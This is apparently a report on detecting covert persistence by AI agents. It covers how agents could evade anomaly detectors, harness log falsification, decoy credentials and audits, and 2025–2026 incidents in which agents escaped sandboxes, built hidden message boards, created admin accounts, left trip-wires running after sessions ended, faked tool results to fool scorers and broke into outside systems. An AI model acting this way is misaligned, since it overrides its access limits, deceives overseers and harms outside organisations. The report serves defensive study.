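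There is less evidence about adaptive insiders. Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated a company of 100 employees, all played by a small language model, and told one of them to steal data. In some runs, Ferrel also told the thief to be cautious and unremarkable. Colleagues suspected a cautious thief less than a random innocent employee, the opposite of what Ferrel had predicted. At least half of the cautious thieves had no colleague who suspected them, while the median innocent employee had two.

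The instruction to be cautious made no detectable difference to the thief's rank on a behaviour-based score. On average, the rank moved by less than five places among the 100 employees. The simulation therefore suggests that reports from colleagues could mislead an organisation even when the behaviour score is unaffected. But messages in the simulated company spread far more evenly than in real email records, and Ferrel does not claim that the result would hold in a real organisation.

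### Would a capable agent always evade detection?

The argument that an agent would evade the detector has four premises: the agent knows how the detector works, it can predict its own score, blending in takes little effort, and it needs to succeed only once.

An agent may well know how detectors work in general, since the methods are public, but a particular organisation's detector is harder to learn about. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) assumes that only security staff can see a detector's scores, but that an adversary can still learn from public sources what normal commands look like. Keeping the choice of model secret gives limited protection because, according to *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2022), inputs designed to fool one model often fool others trained on the same data.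 An organisation should therefore also keep its activity records and the detector's cut-offs away from its agents, though it cannot do this with an agent that administers the security software.

An agent can't predict its score from the formula alone. As the earlier deployment example showed, the score also depends on the choice of baseline, and the agent may not know which baseline applies or what its peers did that day. Dey and colleagues gave their simulated attacker access to the defender's anomaly score so that the attacker could learn to lower it. A deployed agent shouldn't see its score, but an organisation can reveal it by accident. For example, an agent that loses write access whenever its score passes a limit can learn where the limit is. Delaying some responses or sending some alarms only to staff would make the score harder to infer.

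The cost of blending in depends on what the agent wants to do. Take an agent that averages 2 writes outside its workspace per session, with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector with a cut-off of 2.58. The agent can make 2 extra writes in one session without an alarm. If the detector also adds up the writes over n sessions and the baseline stays fixed, the total number of extra writes it tolerates is about

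2.58 × √n

An agent that blends in could make 12 extra writes over 25 sessions and 25 over 100. To make 1,000, it would need about 150,000 sessions, or ten years at 40 sessions a day. Blending in would therefore greatly slow an agent that wants to copy data in bulk. It would barely hinder one that needs a single write to create a foothold, so the organisation has to look for the resulting change in its inventories.

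An agent that leaks a key needs to escape notice only once, but a foothold has to survive every later check. If an organisation has five independent checks, each with a 30 percent chance of finding a given foothold, the chance that one foothold escapes all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The chance that three independent footholds all escape is about 0.5 percent. Finding one also warns the organisation about other copies of the same model. The organisation's odds are worse if the checks make the same mistakes, as the detectors in the PRODIGAL trials often did.

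The organisation can choose checks that use different evidence, and it doesn't have to tell the agent which ones it runs, so the argument is too strong as a general claim. It is most convincing when an agent that can read or alter the organisation's security settings makes a single small change.

### Making records tamper-evident

Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log, kept off the agent's machine, in which entry number i includes a hash computed as

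hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

Here H is the hash function SHA-256 and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash makes the hash of entry 501 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. A gap in the numbering reveals a deleted entry.

Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards. To detect this, the organisation regularly saves the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators cannot change it, and later checks that the log still produces the saved value. Entries added since the last save can still be rewritten. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, hourly saves would leave up to about 130 actions unprotected. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a related method that protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. *A Black Box for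 Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own log, however well the log resists tampering.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. More generally, Zhao proves that if the agent, or the team running it, could break a rule without changing any independent record, no signature or hash chain on their own log can establish that the agent always followed the rule.

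*SoK* checked 38 papers on provenance-based detection and found that 28 either assume that the logs or the software that records them can be trusted, or exclude tampering from their scope.

### Monitors that keep their own record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent's harness, and made the harness falsify that record as it ran. The harness left out a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

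A separate ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods in the harness's record. The ledger, which the harness could not write to, logged messages between the harness and the model, processes started, and files changed. The researchers compared the two in both directions, identifying omissions from entries found only in the ledger and inventions or alterations from those found only in the harness's record.

The researchers also tested the comparison on 84 new runs of three harnesses, with the rules fixed beforehand. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test with five record formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions named in advance. With further exemptions, some written after the researchers had read the records, it flagged one unaltered record. Readers without the ledger were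 much worse at finding alterations. A panel of people flagged 37 percent of altered records and 10 percent of unaltered ones, and one language model flagged 49 percent and 5 percent.

The ledger's two sources of evidence, a log of model traffic and a log of processes, were useful in another test. The researchers made a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The log of model traffic contained the same false results, but the log of processes revealed them as false in all 11 runs in which a software test failed.

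They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape notice. The model found one gap in the first round. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the second round failed, though the repaired check raised two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness. The repaired check still worked against an adversary that knew its rules, which directly addresses the premise about knowing the detector.

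The runs lasted at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that the ledger's operator is honest, which a copy held by someone else can help check. The model provider had its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they all matched the ledger.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks real but isn't needed for any legitimate task. An attempt to use it raises an alarm. *PHANTOM* (2026), which calls such decoys honeytokens, notes that they can still work after a thief has taken them elsewhere.

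Suppose an organisation puts 5 decoys among 45 real credentials, and an agent tries 10 of the 50 at random. The chance that it tries at least one decoy is 69 percent. If it tries only one credential, the chance is 10 percent. An agent that can recognise the decoys will avoid them all. *PHANTOM* warns that decoys made from templates often lack organisation-specific details, such as naming habits, and that both attackers and automated scanners can recognise them.

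The paper describes decoy alerts as highly reliable, but this refers to their precision. The detection rate depends on whether agents look for credentials they don't need and whether they can tell which are fake. Published measurements of either for AI agents are hard to find. As with trap files, precision may be lower for agents than for employees, because a blocked agent might try any key it finds. The resulting alert would correctly identify unapproved access but would be weak evidence of covert persistence. Decoys also miss an agent that uses its existing permissions to create a foothold.

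### Unannounced audits

An agent cannot avoid a random audit by lowering its anomaly score. If an organisation fully reviews a random 1 percent of sessions, an agent with 100 harmful sessions has a 63 percent chance that reviewers will read at least one. With only two harmful sessions, the chance is 2 percent. Inventories taken at unpredictable times are more useful for finding footholds, because one inventory covers the results of every earlier session. They can also find a foothold that exists only between scheduled checks. Agents should not be able to read the audit schedule or distinguish an audit from ordinary work.

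Organisations should audit the monitor as well. Zhao proposes planting known violations, then removing some of the records and counting how often the check still reaches the right verdict. The right verdict would be "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing. Dey and colleagues point out that a successful attack in such an exercise proves that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

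### Frozen reference baselines

A frozen baseline is a copy of the normal profile that the detector stops updating. Suppose an agent normally makes 2 writes per session outside its workspace and adds one more every ten sessions, so that by session 50 it makes 7. If the standard deviation remains 1, the z-score against the rolling average described earlier typically stays below 2, because that average rises along with the writes. The z-score against the frozen baseline is 5.

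The frozen baseline raises more false alarms as legitimate work changes. To handle this, an organisation can keep both baselines and ask the agent's owner for an explanation when their results differ. It should freeze a new copy only after someone has approved the change.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) recommends collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it. If the false positive rate exceeds a set limit, the organisation can stop the learning. The paper also finds that an attacker's influence depends heavily on its share of the training data. This is a problem for monitoring agents because copies of one model could supply nearly all the data for their peer group, whereas one employee among thousands supplies a tiny share.

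Dey and colleagues also proposed keeping a random sample of past normal events, so that the organisation could rebuild a corrupted baseline, and having analysts decide which false alarms to add to it. They had not finished the feedback system, so they could not measure how well it resists slow shifts.

Freezing a baseline doesn't help if the data behind it already included malicious activity. Le (2021), in *A Machine Learning Based Framework for User-Centered Insider Threat Detection*, trained four anomaly detectors on 200 simulated employees from the CERT data and varied the number of malicious ones from 0 to 70. More malicious users made the autoencoder worse but had little effect on the isolation forest. Even so, the autoencoder remained the most accurate of the four until malicious users made up more than 15 percent of the training group. A voting scheme that combined the detectors was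 best or close to best in almost every condition. The malicious users did not adapt to the detectors, so the experiment shows the effect of contaminated data, not deliberate poisoning.

### Do present agents hide from monitoring?

Experiments show that models can hide or falsify things when researchers set up the situation. Ferrel told the simulated thief to be unremarkable, and Dai and colleagues asked a model to write false entries. These experiments don't measure how often an agent would do the same without being asked. Ferrel's simulation also showed limits to the ability itself, because in pilot runs with written reasoning turned on, the thief sometimes described its plan for avoiding suspicion instead of carrying it out.

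Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models lied about what they had done. These experiments come closer to spontaneous concealment, but researchers designed them to provoke misbehaviour, and lying to a user is different from evading a detector.

Evidence from real use is mostly anecdotal. In the abstract of a conference talk, *The Agent Has Root*, the security researcher Rich Lindberg reports that agents in his small fleet failed silently, reached systems without authorisation and made false claims. He gives no rates, and the false claims may have been mistakes.

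Missing records are weak evidence of concealment too. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness they had not modified, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. The harness rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. An analyst who treated every gap as concealment would have wrongly accused the model in about two-thirds of the runs, when the harness's design had caused the gaps.

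Better evidence would show that an agent's behaviour changes when it expects to be watched. Investigators could replay a session many times, telling the agent in half of the replays that staff will review its logs. If it creates an unapproved account much less often in those replays, it is responding to the prospect of review. It might be obeying the rules or hiding its behaviour, so investigators would also need to check whether it still creates accounts where it believes reviewers cannot see them.

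## What security alarms caught in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

The developers of ROME, an agent model linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, learned of the model's misbehavior from firewall alerts. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations by the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed this was an ordinary security incident, caused by a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs.

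The team then compared the alert times with its records of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the actions that caused it. In the most serious case, the agent had opened a tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside bypass the firewall and access the machine remotely. The agent had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them.

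The first explanation was reasonable, because human intruders also open tunnels and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The firewall alerts identified only the servers, so the team needed a second set of records to attribute the traffic to the agent. Matching alerts to episodes by time works well when few episodes run at once. With hundreds running in parallel, many would overlap with any given alert, and the team would need a session identifier on each connection.

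The tunnel was a side channel in the broad sense. It was also a foothold if it stayed open after the episode ended, but the paper does not say whether it did. The paper also gives no dates for the alerts, so it is unclear how long the team spent on the wrong explanation. The team responded by collecting unsafe behaviour from all its logs and training the model on examples of safe conduct in similar situations.

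### OpenAI from May to early July 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives the times of dozens of events to the minute, which is enough to calculate most of the delays. All times here are in UTC. The agents shared the package service described earlier, and many used the same credential for it.

On 12 May, an agent in training could not access a file it needed for its task. It left a note in the package service asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used information from this improvised message board to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then, two weeks after the first note. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July.

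By late June, agents were also using the service during ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent attacks a target program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. On Friday 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in the service to get administrator rights. They created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37, one of which had "admin" in its name. They then began installing plugins that let them run commands on the service. This was covert persistence under the effect-based definition because the access lasted for days, nobody had approved it, and the agents told only each other about it.

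The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but staff expect a hacking test to produce hacking traffic, so tracing the alert to one may have made it look harmless. The two accounts were less than 28 hours old at that point, and anyone who checked the service's account list would have seen them.

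The agents kept their access for eight more days. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the service and it stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found an unauthorised account, the plugins and related configuration changes. They opened a security incident at 19:50, almost nine days after the first account appeared. OpenAI reports no earlier alarm about the accounts or plugins, so staff might have taken much longer to find them if the service had not failed.

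Staff took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### OpenAI from 8 to 20 July

At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. At 16:01, an agent wrote the first message on a new board. Responders had limited the requests agents could send to the package service, but agents could still create folders, so they put their messages in the folder names. The method resembles the Unix directory channel described earlier, except that anyone who looked could have read the messages. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the first message board existed, and thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

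Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying this period. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, an average of over 500 an hour. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

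The next alarm that OpenAI reports came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests by accounts connected with the package service. This was almost 11 days after the first folder message and almost eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines.

Staff did not immediately connect the alert with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation. The two companies therefore had to compare evidence to establish whose agents were responsible.

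Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine that hosted the package service, and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents might have been able to use these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, though OpenAI does not report that they did. In its table of events, OpenAI also lists the 17:11 deletion of some resources that agents had created, but does not say who deleted them. If the agents did, an inventory taken that evening would have missed those resources.

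The table below lists the main traces that the agents left at OpenAI and a suitable detection method for each.

| Trace | First appeared | Staff noticed it | Delay | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in files | 12 May, 17:06 | About 26 May | About 14 days | Graph of who reads and writes the shared service |
| Administrator accounts | 26 June, 20:28 | 5 July, by 19:50 | 9 days | Daily comparison of account lists |
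| Plugins | 26 June, 23:01 | 5 July | 9 days | File integrity monitoring |
| Port sweep | By 27 June | 27 June | Unknown | Baseline of each machine's connections |
| Messages in folder names | 8 July, 16:01 | By 20 July | About 11 days | The same graph, with folder creation included |
| Forged administrator credential | 13 July, 08:46 | After the alert of 19 July | Over 6 days | Matching credentials in use to those issued |
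| New administrator account | 19 July, 16:48 | By 20 July, 00:55 | At most 8 hours | Immediate alert for any new administrator |

A daily comparison of account lists would have cut the nine days to one at most. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because agents found another way out within two days of losing their administrator accounts. Detecting the messages would probably have helped more, since agents used the board to share credentials and methods. (On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The table of events gives a creation time for only one of them, so the others may have existed for minutes or days.)

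A graph of readers and writers should have easily detected the message board. These agents had no approved reason to communicate, so any note that one wrote and another read was a side channel, and an analyst would not have needed to calculate how many shared files to expect by chance. But in May and June, the shared credential would have made many runs look like a single user. Ordinary downloads also add files to the service's cache, so a simple rule against writing to it would have raised constant false alarms.

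METR also describes agents that set up automatic "trip-wires", which sent information to the board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. To catch this, a monitor could look for programs that keep running after the session that started them has ended.

OpenAI's data also suggest looking first at agents working on tasks that no model has ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. An impossible task may be a rough counterpart to the stress that often precedes misuse by employees. Organisations can observe it more easily than stress, because they can list the tasks that no model has completed.

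### Falsified records

METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in about 1,300 transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false tool results, which the agents produced by making the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR saw were small tests.

The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer. They had worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got the flags. They discussed the deception in their written reasoning and did not try to hide that reasoning. The steps that set up the false results also remained visible.

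These cases are stronger evidence of spontaneous concealment than the experiments in which researchers told a model to hide something. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and showed little interest in human reviewers, but a security monitor that relied on the same transcripts would have received the same false results. METR searched for falsified results with a language model, which missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7 percent.

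OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors, but METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use other records. OpenAI also says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Investigators can therefore differ about purpose even when they have access to the agents' reasoning, which is another reason to define covert persistence by effect.

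### What Hugging Face detected

At OpenAI, the agents misused access they had been given. At Hugging Face, they were outsiders who got in partly by using other people's credentials, much like Anderson's masqueraders. Hugging Face detected them with a system that looks for anomalies in its telemetry and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. The company says a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion, which supports the case for combining weak signals. It does not say how many false alarms the system normally raises.

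In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and METR notes that the company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. If staff first acted that Monday, the agents had already been running commands on the company's machines for 32 to 46 hours. Hugging Face later decided to page staff about serious alarms on any day of the week, which suggests that an alarm may have gone unanswered over the weekend, though the company did not say so in its disclosure.

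The weekend was also the busiest time. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, covers the roughly 17,600 actions mentioned earlier. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
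| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

Two-thirds of the actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, but the totals do not show how much Hugging Face's detectors could pick up. Investigators reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. More than a quarter of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had extracted anything from Hugging Face's production servers.

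Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident to avoid the same delay.

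### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

Anthropic discovered its main incidents by searching old records. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It had found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems.

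The search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

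All four incidents happened during hacking tests by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live alarm could have interrupted the models long before they finished. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at a public software repository and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. An inventory of Anthropic's own machines would not have shown the account or the package.

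In its September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases and no coordination between agents. These findings differ sharply from what METR found at OpenAI, but they are Anthropic's own conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

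When investigators replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with edits that made it clearer that the model was on the real internet, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that the model was somewhat sensitive to observation in how it described its actions, but not in the actions themselves.

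The UK AI Security Institute found another incident in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a less dangerous case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model sent the tip on 18 July, 83 days before the public disclosure. The tip ended up as spam, and no investigator followed it up. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

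This incident exposes a gap in the common type of monitoring that only checks for rule breaches, although it was not a case of covert persistence. The instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but did not forbid submitting forms, so such a monitor could have let the tip through. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

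### Would newer safeguards have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion, in part because filters against dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' output. But every agent in ExploitGym is told to hack something, so the filters would presumably have flagged well-behaved agents too. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 were on the message board. If the filters had flagged every run, at most about 6 percent of the alarms would have pointed to an agent on the board.

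OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested. This is better evidence because the system judges individual actions. However, OpenAI gives no false positive rate, and it tested runs it already knew were involved in the incident. Creating a folder might not need elevated permissions, and if it doesn't, the system would not have checked the messages.

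Another preliminary result is that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI uses the harness and standing instructions from its products. This would prevent many incidents but would not help detect the rest.

OpenAI's most specific claim is that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July, about nine days before the real one. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so catching the same incident is a weak test of whether it would catch a new one. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it provides no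 independent check of any of these claims.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors are more informative because they include failures. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in some of its products would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors relied on that description. OpenAI's system also examines actions, which may protect it against this error, but OpenAI has not published a comparable test.

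An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Under this rule, an unexplained port sweep would stop the run by default. How often the rule would interrupt harmless work depends on how often the alarms are false, and OpenAI has not published that rate. Staff could also repeat the mistake of 27 June by finding an innocent explanation within half an hour and letting the run continue.

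### Failures of sensing, interpretation and response

Detection can fail because no alarm fires, because people misunderstand the alarm, or because they act too late or do too little. The January incident at Anthropic was the first kind of failure. The transcripts recorded what Claude did, but nobody examined them for months. The same kind of failure occurred during the nine days when OpenAI had no alarm about the new administrator accounts, and during most of the 11 days when agents sent messages through folder names.

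The ROME team's sensor worked, but the team misinterpreted the alerts, at first attributing them to the wrong cause. The decision by OpenAI's staff on 27 June to let the run continue was probably also a failure of interpretation, because they found the right cause but seem to have underestimated its importance. If they did understand the danger, it was a failure of response. The delay of five and a half hours on 19 July was more clearly a failure of response, although responders needed some of that time to work out what was happening.

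These failures need different remedies. More sensors would not have changed the decision of 27 June, and they could have made it harder by adding false alarms. Faster paging would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident, because there was no alarm to pass on. The ROME team needed a link between the firewall's records and the agent's sessions.

The share of disclosed incidents that began with an alarm can't be used as a detection rate, because disclosed incidents include only the harmful cases that somebody found and chose to publish. These cases are also likely to be unusually conspicuous. ROME's agent set off a firewall alert, and OpenAI's agents crashed a server. An agent that left one unused key behind might never be disclosed.

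The unit of counting is also unclear. The OpenAI case could count as one incident, 1,200 agents or 22 administrator accounts, and the four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs. Companies rarely publish how many alarms they dismissed, so the disclosures do not give a false positive rate either.

Anthropic's large search comes closest to measuring the detection rate, since it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents, the true detection rate could be as low as 40 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic had found them through earlier searches of the same kind of records, so the sample would lack incidents that such searches tend to miss.
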